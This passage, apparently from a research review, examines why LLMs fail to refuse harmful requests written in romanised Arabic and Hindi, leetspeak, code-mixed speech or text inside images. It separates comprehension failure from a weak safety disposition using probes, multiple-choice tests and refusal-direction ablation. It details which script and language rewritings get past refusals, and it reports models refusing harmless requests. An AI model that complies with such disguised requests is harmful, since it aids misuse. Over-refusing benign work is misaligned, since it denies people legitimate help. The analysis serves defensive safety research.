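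In the lowest-resource languages, misunderstanding may explain much of what *Minionese* counts as successful attacks. Any reply that the judge doesn't label a refusal counts as a success, and the filter for incoherent replies checks their language, length and characters but not their relevance. Llama's 100% attack success rate in Yoruba, together with a probe that performs near chance, is what we'd expect from a model that can't understand the request.

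Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also rewrote the requests to suit local culture, which makes bad translation a less likely explanation. For each language, the researchers took the difference r between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, then compared it with the English difference:

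retained signal = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A retained signal of 100% would mean that harmful requests in another language move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful requests in English do. A negative value means that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones. The retained signal was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairings of language and model in the main results, and negative in several. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. Native speakers who read the replies also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili.

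These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. In Llama, the retained signal for Amharic was −7.4%, so on average the harmful requests scored below the harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found the reverse for the same language in a Llama model, with an AUROC well above chance. They used a different layer, a direction based on ten languages instead of one, and the easy Alpaca comparison. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same requests.

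Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the harmful ideas but don't pass them on to the refusal mechanism. As evidence that the ideas are encoded, they report that literal and culturally adapted requests produced nearly the same r, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But both versions of r subtract the same harmless average, so any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless sets raises the similarity. The native speakers also described Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages, and Qwen mixed Chinese and Japanese into its Amharic. Misunderstanding could explain much of the lost signal, but not all of it, since Mistral gave at least one coherent Swahili reply that complied with a harmful request. The researchers call their evidence correlational and note that splitting Amharic into many small tokens probably distorts it.

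### From information to understanding

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. Llorente-Saguer compared models that had only been pretrained, models with safety training, and models deliberately altered to remove their ability to refuse. Within each model family, the best probes separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in all three types, with AUROCs no more than 0.013 apart. Information about harm is therefore present even in models with no tendency to refuse, so finding it in a model that complied is not evidence that safety training nearly worked.

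A probe can find signs of harm in a model's activations even if the model didn't understand the request. A model that knows little Yoruba might recognise only one word, the name of a weapon. Its activations would differ from those for a recipe request, and a probe would pick that up, but the model couldn't tell whether the user wanted to build the weapon, report it or read about its history. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that P(understanding) is high in the formula for harmful compliance.

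A model can have a low harm score whether or not it understands the request. It may understand every word but not class the request as harmful, perhaps because its training examples of that harm were all in English, and could then give detailed help. A model that can't read the request may also score low, so researchers need to test comprehension separately, for example by asking the model to pick the correct paraphrase from several that mention the same dangerous object.

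## Arabic and Hindi requests written in Latin letters

Bin Safi ran a comprehension test of this kind on requests in Arabic, Hindi and English. Many Arabic and Hindi speakers type their languages in Latin letters, which is called romanisation. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that more than four-fifths of the Hindi messages in their data from an Indian maternal health service were romanised.

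Models refuse far fewer harmful requests when Arabic or Hindi is written in Latin letters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 91% of them in Arabic script and 11.5% in Latin letters. One explanation is that safety training covers only the usual script. Another is that the model can't read the text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) call this "safety-by-failure" in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Bin Safi argues for a third explanation, that the model can work out the meaning when asked to but doesn't do so when it replies to the request.

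### Three rewritings of the same requests

The experiment used 200 AdvBench requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, each in its usual script and in one rewritten form. Ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered all six versions of each request once. Each rewritten form helps rule out a different explanation.

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters, with digits for some Arabic letters. Arabic speakers use it in chat, so nobody can dismiss a model's failure on it as an artefact of an invented code. But Arabizi has no single standard. According to *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), the digit 8 stands for one letter in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia and for another in Algeria and Morocco. A model has to learn these spellings from examples, so it might fail because its training data contained too few.

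The Hindi rewriting addresses that possibility by using ITRANS, a fixed scheme for typing Devanagari (the usual Hindi script) in Latin characters. Bin Safi argues that a shortage of romanised Hindi can't explain a failure, because anyone who knows the scheme can convert one form into the other. The argument holds only if the model knows the scheme.

The English rewriting, leetspeak, replaces some letters with digits. Poor knowledge of English can't explain a failure to refuse requests written this way, because these models refuse nearly all of the same requests in plain English.

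The table gives the average outcome across the ten models.

| Outcome | Arabic script | Arabizi | Devanagari | ITRANS | Plain English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% | 98.0% | 47.8% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 51.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

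When rewriting a request stopped a model from refusing, the model usually gave an off-topic reply instead. An on-topic reply can also be harmless, for instance if it only warns about explosives, so a second language model checked all 548 on-topic replies for specific, usable harmful content. It found such content in 116, about 1% of the 12,000 replies. No model's rate exceeded 4.5% on any type of rewriting. Models gave 66 of the harmful replies to requests in the usual scripts and 50 to rewritten requests, so rewriting removed most refusals without making the models more harmful.

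These replies were limited to 96 tokens, so some may have stopped before they reached anything specific. When Bin Safi raised the limit to 256 tokens for five of the models, the rate was still at most 4.0% for any combination of model and rewriting. But the longer test left out Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, which had the highest rates in the main test.

Ifebi and colleagues report a 99% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on romanised Hindi, counting every coherent reply that isn't a refusal. In Bin Safi's test, the same model refused 9% of ITRANS requests, so counting everything else as a success would give 91%, close to Ifebi and colleagues' figure. But only 25.5% of its replies in Bin Safi's test were on topic, and 4.5% had specific harmful content. *IndicJR* (2026) reports that romanisation often lowered the success rate for South Asian languages when the model had to reply in a fixed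 format.

Human readers had found much the same pattern in GPT-4's replies. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, sent the model 520 harmful requests in three Latin-letter forms of Arabic. GPT-4 misunderstood 61% of them in chat spelling with digits, 46% in chat spelling without digits, and 29% in the accented transliteration that learners use. As misunderstanding fell, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.5% to 10.2% and then 12.1%, so misunderstanding was probably keeping the rate down.

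### Why a refusal doesn't prove understanding

Bin Safi first judged comprehension in the usual way, by the reply, counting it as "engaged" if it answered or refused the request. This is circular, because a measure that treats every refusal as proof of understanding can't be used to test whether models refuse what they understand. A model that refused all strange-looking text would score 100%.

Gemma 3 1B probably refused many of the ITRANS requests without understanding them. It refused 59% and answered none, which gives it an engagement score of 59%. But when it had to convert ITRANS requests into Devanagari, only 22.5% of its attempts had a character similarity of at least 0.5 to the correct text.

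Harmless requests give more direct evidence of whether a model understood. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, found that Llama 3 8B refused 83.8% of harmful Arabizi requests but also 49.6% of harmless ones. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, refused 70.0% and 45.0%. Fanar, another Arabic model, refused 43.8% and 3.3%. Fanar refused the fewest harmful requests of the three, but its refusals are much better evidence of understanding because it rarely refused harmless ones. These rates are rough, since the automated judge was right about only 77.5% of the Arabizi replies that people checked. Al Ghanim and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet declined a romanised request for a blog post about friendship, citing copyright.

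The circularity also weakens one of Bin Safi's supporting results. Across the ten models, refusal of harmful Arabizi requests had a correlation of 0.96 with engagement on harmless ones. This could mean that models that understand Arabizi better refuse more harmful requests. But refusing a harmless request also counts as engagement, so a model that refuses text because it looks strange would score high on both measures.

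### Choosing a meaning without replying

In a response-free test, the model never replies to the request, so a refusal can't affect the score. Bin Safi showed the model a rewritten request with four possible meanings in the usual script, labelled A to D. The test compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters as its next token and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. This produced a choice even if the model would have refused the request.

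Small models often favour particular answer letters regardless of the question. In an early version of the test, Gemma 3 1B chose B for only 2 of 180 questions, though the right answers were evenly spread. Each question therefore appeared four times, with the right answer in each position once, so a model that always chooses A gets exactly 25%.

The wrong options also had to be hard to eliminate. At first they were other requests about the same kind of harm, which a model might rule out after recognising a single word. When Bin Safi replaced them with the three requests that shared the most content words with the right answer, using length to break ties, average accuracy fell by only 2.8 points.

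Finally, a format check replaced the rewritten request with an exact copy of the right option. A model that matches the two identical texts less than 90% of the time can't handle the question format, so its other scores mean little. Six of the eighteen combinations of model and rewriting failed, including all three for Gemma 2 9B. In the other twelve, the share of requests the models identified was 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points higher than the share they engaged with.

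The table shows the Arabizi and ITRANS results for 50 requests. The first figure in each "identified" column is for options in the usual script, and the second is for options in English.

| Model | Arabizi, identified | Arabizi, engaged | ITRANS, identified | ITRANS, engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | failed check / 56.0% | 32% | 80.5% / 61.5% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% / 50.5% | 20% | 55.5% / 47.0% | 32% |
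| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.5% / 63.0% | 10% | 95.0% / 75.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.5% / 56.5% | 4% | 96.5% / 68.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% / 63.0% | 16% | 97.5% / 70.5% | 28% |

Qwen3 4B, the standard example, identified 78.5% of the Arabizi requests. Of the full set of 200, it refused 5% in Arabizi and 94% in Arabic script.

The English options are there because Arabizi spells out the sounds of Arabic, so a model could match a few sounds to the Arabic options without knowing what the words mean. With English options, identification still exceeded engagement in all ten combinations, by 15.0 to 53.5 points. But Qwen3 4B's score on Arabizi fell from 78.5% with Arabic options to 56.5% with English ones, although it matched requests in Arabic script to the same English options 97.5% of the time. Some of its higher score may therefore have come from matching sounds. The English options still leave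 a few clues, because Arabic borrows words such as "script" whose romanised spelling looks much like the English.

### Guessing and other shortcuts

A model can also get a quarter of the answers right by guessing, and the reported gaps don't allow for this. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

which gives k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. For Qwen3 4B on Arabizi, k is 71% with Arabic options and 42% with English ones, still far above its 4% engagement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 42.0% score on Arabizi shrinks to 23%, barely more than its engagement of 20%. With English options, its ITRANS score shrinks to 29%, slightly below its engagement of 32%. The Qwen models clearly can identify many requests that they don't engage with. There is little sign of this in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma 3 4B depend on the language of the options.

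*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. The near-paraphrase rule might make this possible here. All three wrong options resemble the right one, so the right one may share the most words with the others. Repeating the test without the rewritten request would show how much this clue helps. It probably doesn't explain the high scores, which were slightly higher before Bin Safi introduced the rule.

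Letter probabilities can also misrepresent a model's written answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the most probable letter differed from Llama 2 7B's written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Accuracy was 34.9% when they scored the most probable letter and 41.0% when they scored the written answer. An error in that direction would make comprehension look worse than it is, so it can't account for the Qwen results.

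Bin Safi also had six models convert 200 ITRANS requests into Devanagari. The correct text is known, so a program could score the output by character similarity without a judge. Five models passed on more than 97% of the requests, but passing only required a similarity of 0.5, and their average similarity was between 0.77 and 0.93. A model can also convert letters without understanding the words, just as a person can learn to read Greek aloud without following it. Gemma 2 2B passed on every request but engaged with only 6% of them.

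### Refusal of the requests a model can identify

Models refuse more than 90% of these harmful requests in the usual scripts. If identifying a request in Latin letters meant understanding it in the ordinary way, they should refuse most of the ones they can identify. Bin Safi counted a request as recovered if the model chose its meaning in at least three of the four positions. The models refused 18.0% of the 440 recovered requests and 8.1% of the other 160.

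Models do seem more likely to refuse recovered requests. After allowing for differences between models and rewritings, the odds of a refusal were 2.44 times as high for these requests, though the comparison is imprecise because the 8.1% represents only 13 refusals. But 82% of the recovered requests got no refusal, which is hard to explain if the models understood them while replying and had as strong a tendency to refuse as in the usual scripts. The replies suggest that the models lacked understanding, because a model that understood a request but had lost its tendency to refuse should have answered it, and these models mostly wrote about something else.

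### Decoding before answering

If the models can recover a meaning but don't use it, making them write it out first should help. Bin Safi tried this with five models and 50 requests per rewriting. In the first turn, the model converts the request to its usual script, and in the second it receives that output as if it were a new request.

Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and rewriting, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The table averages refusal over the five models.

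| Rewriting | Sent as it is | After the model decodes it | In the usual script | Average similarity of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% | 0.65 |
| ITRANS | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% | 0.90 |
| Leetspeak | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% | 0.78 |

Most of the benefit is in ITRANS, which the models decode best. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on ITRANS requests rose from 34% to 86%, closing 79% of the gap to its rate in Devanagari. Results for Arabizi hardly improved. Llama 3.2 3B decoded leetspeak badly, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%.

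Qwen3 4B's result on Arabizi fits the main claim poorly. The model identified 78.5% of the requests, but after decoding them itself, it refused none of the 50, down from three. The average similarity of its decodings was 0.62. If the model decodes a harmful word as a harmless one, it answers a harmless request in the second turn. Qwen3 4B could evidently pick the right meaning from four options but often couldn't produce it unaided. Partial understanding of the text explains this at least as well as full understanding that the model doesn't act on.

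What the successes prove is also unclear, because the second turn returns the request to a familiar script, in which the five models already refused 82% to 100% of the requests. A rise in refusal therefore shows that the decoding kept enough of the request to trigger a refusal, but not that the model had the meaning available during its ordinary reply. For ITRANS, it doesn't necessarily show that the model understood the request in the first turn, since a simple program could do the same conversion.

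Converting the script also helps with tasks that don't involve refusal. Khullar and colleagues had models sort health messages by urgency and scored the models from 0 to 100 on a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms. Qwen3 80B scored 70.5 on romanised messages and 78.0 after GPT-4o had converted them to their usual scripts, almost the same as its 78.2 on messages that people had written in those scripts. The gain in refusal may therefore come from better performance on familiar text in general. Conversion did not help in *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), where a rule-based program converted romanised Bangla back to Bangla script with errors in 14% to 21% of characters and recovered essentially none of the lost performance.

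Decoding may still be a useful safeguard, whatever it shows about why the models failed. When Al Ghanim and colleagues told GPT-4 to convert transliterated Arabic before answering, refusals rose from 36% to 83% and unsafe replies fell from 12.1% to 0.8%. But neither they nor Bin Safi reports how often models refuse harmless requests after decoding.

Bin Safi argues that more safety training, the obvious alternative, doesn't address the failure when a model doesn't understand the request. It can still help a little. Zbib and colleagues trained five models on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals in standard Arabic, with no Arabizi. Refusal rates for harmful Arabizi requests rose by 4.8 to 13.3 percentage points, though no model reached 90%. The harm gap also widened in four of the five models, so those four weren't just refusing more of everything.

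### Two regimes inside the models

Bin Safi then tested whether the refusals that remain after requests are rewritten in Latin letters depend on the same internal mechanism as ordinary refusals. The test removed the refusal direction found with usual-script requests while the model responded again to rewritten requests it had refused. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect in any of the five combinations tested.

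| Model and rewriting | Engaged, out of all requests | Refusals tested | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B, leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Bin Safi distinguishes two regimes. When a model understands little of a rewritten request, its few refusals come from the ordinary refusal mechanism, which most such requests never reach. When it understands the request well, refusal depends on something that the ordinary refusal direction doesn't capture. Better decoding should therefore help in the first regime, and safety training in more scripts should help in the second.

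The results don't fit this account neatly. Gemma 3 27B belongs to the first regime, but it engaged with 88% of Arabizi requests, the same share as Llama 3.2 3B with leetspeak. Gemma 3 1B may mostly be refusing requests it doesn't understand, in which case its refusals are weak evidence of how it treats requests it does understand.

The case for a second regime in Gemma 2 9B depends on how one counts compliance. When a program looked for refusal phrases, removing the English direction eliminated 93.5% of refusals in plain English but only 25.5% in leetspeak. When a language model judged the replies, the figures were 26% in English and 29% in leetspeak, so there was no drop. However, the two tests used neighbouring layers rather than the same one.

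Llama 3.2 3B is a better example. Removing its English direction eliminated 22% to 30% of refusals in English and at most 2% in leetspeak. Removing its Arabic direction eliminated 51% of refusals in English, so a difference in how the input looks doesn't by itself stop a direction from working. The evidence for the second regime therefore comes mainly from one small model.

Bin Safi also tested whether a single activation carries the missing information, by copying the activation at the final position of a usual-script request into the model while it processed the Latin-letter version. In 27 of 30 combinations, the activation from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as the one from the matching request, to within 10 points. The activation at that position seems to carry a general signal to refuse and little about the particular request, which fits the finding by Zhao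 and colleagues that the refusal signal appears at the end of the prompt. Bin Safi planned only this analysis in advance. The others were devised after the data came in, so their patterns are more likely to be due to chance, especially with 50 requests per test.

### Recovering a meaning and using it

The four-way test names the script, tells the model to look for the meaning, and lists the right answer among the options. An ordinary request gives no such help, so the model has to notice that the text is romanised Arabic, work out what it means, and keep track of that meaning while it writes. A model can pass the test and still fail to do this, much as a student may recognise the right translation of a sentence but be unable to translate it. Other multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that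 models score lower when they have to produce an answer than when they choose one.

A simple control would be to name the script in the ordinary request too. If off-topic replies then became rare, the models had mainly failed to recognise the written form. The control would need matched harmless requests, because naming the script can itself cause refusals, as announcing look-alike letters did for Llama 3.1 8B.

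Similar gaps occur without safety training. Khullar's team compared health messages in romanised and usual scripts, keeping only pairs in which a model's written reasoning showed it had understood both. The score was still 70.9 for the romanised messages and 74.8 for the others. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) concerns questions that models answer wrongly even though researchers can read the right answer from their activations. Those answers were no easier to elicit than answers that researchers couldn't read. A test may therefore detect information inside a model that plays no part in what the model writes.

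This matters for the formula that splits harmful compliance into understanding a request and complying with it once understood. Qwen3 4B gave an on-topic reply to only one of the 200 Arabizi requests. If it understood 78.5% of them, it answered fewer than 1% of the requests it understood and looks extremely safe. If it understood only the 11 that it refused or answered, it answered 9% of them. The 9% figure relies on the circular measure. The lower figure assumes that the model used its ability to understand Arabizi, which it may not have done.

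Bin Safi didn't test the strongest models, so neither figure is a guide to how they behave. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score fell by only 2.6 points on romanised messages, so a similar model should give few off-topic replies, and its safety disposition would matter more.

Researchers could try to measure understanding during the reply by making the model restate each request before responding. But restating the request changes the behavior they are measuring, since it sharply reduced harmful replies in the invented encoding that Li and colleagues tested.

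## Spoken requests and images

A model that takes speech or images can misunderstand a request before it starts to interpret the meaning, by mishearing a word or failing to read the writing in a picture. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on spoken requests, some of which switch between two languages mid-sentence, as many multilingual people do.

The researchers started with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. They translated these from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian, mixed each pair of languages, and had software read the results aloud. A speaker fluent in all five languages checked the text and the audio. GPT-4.1 then labelled each reply to a harmful request as a refusal, harmful compliance or "deflection" (an off-topic reply). For harmless requests, compliance means doing the task correctly.

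The table gives the averages for the nine models, with refusal first, then deflection, then compliance.

| Speech | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% / 2.00% / 16.39% | 24.6% / 4.6% / 70.9% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.32% / 3.67% / 17.01% | 24.8% / 7.4% / 67.6% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% / 9.28% / 20.92% | 27.3% / 16.7% / 55.7% |

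Compliance with harmless requests fell and deflection more than tripled, which shows that mixing made the speech harder to understand. A model can't help with a request it doesn't understand, so this effect alone should have lowered harmful compliance too. But harmful compliance, the product of P(understanding) and P(complying | understood), rose even though P(understanding) fell, so P(complying | understood) must have risen.

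### The same argument, model by model

Some of the nine models may fit the argument and others may not, and an average over all nine would not show this. This table compares speech in one language with speech that mixes two languages other than English.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Harmless compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% → 7.9% | 76.6% → 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% → 16.8% | 87.3% → 79.0% |
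| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% → 12.3% | 79.6% → 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 65.3% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% → 14.2% | 56.0% → 34.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% → 33.0% | 86.4% → 61.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% → 27.8% | 47.8% → 37.0% |
| Voxtral | 46.8% → 49.8% | 96.0% → 68.5% |
| SALMoNN | 24.8% → 10.7% | 27.6% → 12.7% |

Gemini's results support the argument most strongly. It handled harmless requests almost as well as before, but its compliance with harmful requests nearly tripled. GPT-4o's results were similar.

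Voxtral's harmful compliance rose by three points, which could be chance, but a loss of comprehension should have lowered it. The share of harmless requests that Voxtral did not deflect fell from 98.0% to 82.2%. If its disposition had stayed the same, harmful compliance should have fallen to about 39%, but Ceccatelli and colleagues measured 49.8%.

By contrast, SALMoNN's compliance with harmful and harmless requests fell by almost the same proportion, as we'd expect if it had only become less able to handle the speech. Even in one language, it answered about a quarter of both harmful and harmless requests, and it refused 61.8% of the harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been empty replies, which the judge counted as refusals. SALMoNN's 10.7% is therefore poor evidence of safety.

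The comparison is flawed because the one-language average includes English, in which models usually complied least, while the last condition, mixed speech, leaves it out. If no model had ever complied in English, the average for the other four languages would be 20.5%, nearly the same as the 20.9% for mixed speech. The rise in the average might therefore come from leaving out English rather than from mixing languages. For Gemini, GPT-4o, Gemma 3n and the two Qwen models, the rise is too large for this to explain. GPT-4o, for example, complied with at most 8.5% of requests in the other four languages, against 16.8% in mixed speech.

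### Missing one word

The argument also treats understanding as all or nothing, but partial misunderstanding can increase harmful compliance. A model that hears most of a sentence but misses the word that makes it harmful has less reason to refuse, and it may still write something on topic that the judge counts as harmful.

A second experiment gives evidence for this worry. Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted meaningless words near the harmful terms, leaving every original word in place. When the inserted words amounted to half the original length, average refusal fell from 76.2% to 63.4% and harmful compliance rose from 18.4% to 24.6%. They suggest that the models stop recognising the dangerous terms but keep enough of the context to comply. That explanation describes a comprehension failure, though a small one, and fits poorly with their conclusion that the problem is safety training and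 not capability. Researchers could separate the two by asking the models to repeat the key term from each harmful request and counting only the requests where they repeat it correctly.

There is also some doubt about the judge's labels. In 120 comparisons of its harmful labels with human labels, the humans chose deflection 23 times. Agreement was lowest, at 76.7%, on speech mixing two languages other than English. The average rise would disappear if about 22% of the harmful labels for this mixed speech were wrong and all the labels for single languages were correct. GPT-4o's rise would disappear only if about 60% were wrong, which is hard to believe.

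Ceccatelli and colleagues also gave the models standard tests of spoken maths, transcription and topic recognition. Voxtral solved 72.9% of the maths problems, so a general inability to follow speech doesn't explain its harmful replies. But these tests used one language at a time, so they don't measure how well a model follows speech that mixes languages. They also gave conflicting results for Gemma 3n, which scored 94.0% on transcription but solved 2.1% of the maths problems, mostly because it gave no answer.

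### Writing inside images

Malik and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which harmful replies become rarer as the language becomes less familiar. They translated 1,680 harmful questions into 11 languages besides English and sent them to three models that take images as well as text. Two of the models, PALO and PARROT, learned most of their languages late in training, from translated examples. The third, Qwen3-VL, was trained on multilingual data at several stages.

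With typed questions, PALO and PARROT gave unsafe replies 24% to 33% of the time in languages they know well, such as English and Spanish. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused in those languages either. In another test, the harmful words appeared inside an image, and the typed question only told the model to follow them. PALO's unsafe rate reached 35% when the text in the image was in English but was at most 4% for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, with almost no refusals. In the published examples, PALO describes things that aren't in the picture or repeats itself.

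This makes comprehension failure the most likely explanation for PALO's low rates, but nobody tested comprehension directly. Malik and colleagues inferred the failure from low rates of both harm and refusal. Their judge also marked gibberish as safe, and the safety test included no matched harmless questions.

In one variation, which comes close to a controlled test, the researchers left the writing in the image unchanged but put the typed question in English. Unsafe replies then increased in several languages. If the models couldn't read the writing at all, changing the question shouldn't have had this effect, so part of the difficulty in those languages must have come from the typed question. This weakens the claim that the models fail simply because they can't read non-English scripts in images.

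On typed questions, Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate ranged from 3% in English to 16% in Bengali. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the questions and has real gaps in its safety training, which is reasonable for typed questions. For writing in images, they say that Qwen3-VL reads the harmful words and refuses because of them. But its refusal rate there was between 4% and 21%, and its unsafe rate between 5% and 16%, so at least 63% of its replies were neither. Those replies could be sensible harmless answers or the same confusion that PALO showed. Qwen3-VL also differs from PALO in its underlying language model and in much else, so comparing the two can't show that multilingual training made the difference.

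### Asking the model what it perceives

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, did test comprehension. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms using text, images, video and speech. For each input, they also asked the model a separate, harmless question about what it could see or hear. Five language models compared its description with the original request and voted on whether it had understood. The main measure leaves out everything it hadn't:

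conditional harmful rate = harmful replies to understood inputs / all understood inputs

This directly estimates P(complying | understood). The estimate averaged 16.4% across 11 models for inputs of a single kind and 37.1% for inputs that combined speech, text and either images or video. It rose in every model, from 7.3% to 11.3% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.6% to 60.2% in MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model. If the votes were right, a failure to perceive the input can't explain these increases. The votes matched human labels for 94.2% of a sample of 500 replies.

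The measure has two weaknesses. A model may understand different requests in each form, so the rates may not cover exactly the same requests. It may also be able to describe a request but not use that understanding when it answers, similar to the gap Bin Safi found with Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters.

### Crossing recognition with refusal

A model can also describe an input without recognising that it is dangerous. Two studies from late 2026 therefore sort replies into four outcomes, based on whether the model recognised the harm and whether it refused, though they name the outcomes differently.

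| Recognised the harm? | Refused? | *Safety for Whom?* | *Compositional Unalignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ideal Guard | Genuine refusal |
| Yes | No | Alignment Gap | Informed compliance |
| No | Yes | Reflexive Refusal | Blind refusal |
| No | No | Comprehension Gap | Deflection |

"Deflection" in the last column means any answer that shows no awareness of the hazard, including one that is on topic and dangerous. In the speech study, it means an off-topic reply.

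*Safety for Whom?* is about assistants in devices such as camera glasses, which capture what the wearer sees. It pairs 2,902 harmful questions with short first-person videos. In a separate test, the model has to say what the user wants to do, who it could harm, how, and with what result. A judge marks the action right or wrong and gives up to five points for the harm: one for the person affected, two for how the harm comes about, and two for the consequence. The model is counted as having "understood" if it gets the action right and scores at least three points for the harm.

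For spoken questions, the table gives the share of all requests that fall in each cell. The last column, calculated from the others, compares how often a model refused requests it understood with how often it refused those it did not understand.

| Model | Ideal Guard | Reflexive Refusal | Alignment Gap | Comprehension Gap | Refused if understood / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8% | 15.8% | 23.5% | 43.9% | 42% / 26% |
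| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 41.7% | 30% / 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 7.2% | 6.2% | 24.0% | 62.6% | 23% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 30% / 18% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% | 31% / 25% |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 7.1% | 26.7% | 12.8% | 53.4% | 36% / 33% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 36.7% | 63% / 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% | 50% / 25% |
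| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 88% / 65% |

Across all nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests the models understood and 24.4% for those they didn't. This difference overstates the link between understanding and refusal, because Muse Spark both understands more and refuses more than the other models. Within a single model, the gap averages about 16 percentage points.

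Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of the requests and failed to refuse half of those. In one example, it identified a plan to record someone secretly, explained the loss of privacy, and still suggested where to hide the camera. Failures like this are the clearest evidence of a weak safety disposition, though the separate test of understanding includes an instruction to think about harm, which an ordinary question doesn't.

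The two right-hand cells include every reply that neither refuses nor warns the user, even if the model only said that it couldn't make out the video. They therefore don't measure harmful compliance, and VITA's 64.5% may include many replies that were confused but harmless.

### Refusal without recognition

VITA and Baichuan did not recognize the harm in most of the requests they refused (83% and 79%), compared with 13% for Muse Spark. Baichuan refused about a third of requests, whether or not it had understood them. It also refused the secret recording request, but labeled it harmless in the separate test.

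A sensitive word or an odd input can trigger a refusal like this, so the same request without it might get an answer. Models can also refuse harmless requests. When Ceccatelli and colleagues told models to reconstruct each spoken request in English and check its intent before replying, GPT-4o refused 88.2% of the harmful requests and 89.3% of the harmless ones.

In some of these refusals, the model probably recognized the harm, but the test missed it. A model that explains how the harm would happen but gets the victim and the consequence wrong scores two points out of five and fails. The problem is worse in *Compositional Unalignment*, where a judge looks for recognition in the reply itself and so tends to mark a curt refusal as showing none. *Safety for Whom?* avoids this by using separate questions, but a model that declined to answer those too would appear to have understood nothing.

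Neither test shows that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Every request in *Safety for Whom?* is harmful, so a model that treats everything as harmful has an advantage. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored higher on identifying the harm (64.5%) than on identifying the action (56.5%), which suggests that it sometimes named a plausible danger without identifying what the user wanted.

### Perceiving, combining and judging

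Someone wearing camera glasses might look at two bottles of cleaning fluid and ask aloud whether mixing them would clean better. The assistant has to hear the question, read the labels, work out that the user means those two bottles, and know that the mixture could give off poisonous gas. A failure at any of these steps may produce much the same reply.

*Safety for Whom?* scores models separately on identifying the action and the harm, which helps locate the failure. VITA identified the action in only 33.7% of cases, so it mostly failed to perceive the scene or put it together. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B identified the action in 75.3% of cases but scored only 37.4% on the harm. The name "Comprehension Gap" is misleading for this model, because it identified the action but missed the harm in 44.1% of requests. It can have refused at most 6.2% of all requests while making this mistake. So at least 38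 points of its 62.6% Comprehension Gap are requests where it identified the action, missed the harm and didn't refuse.

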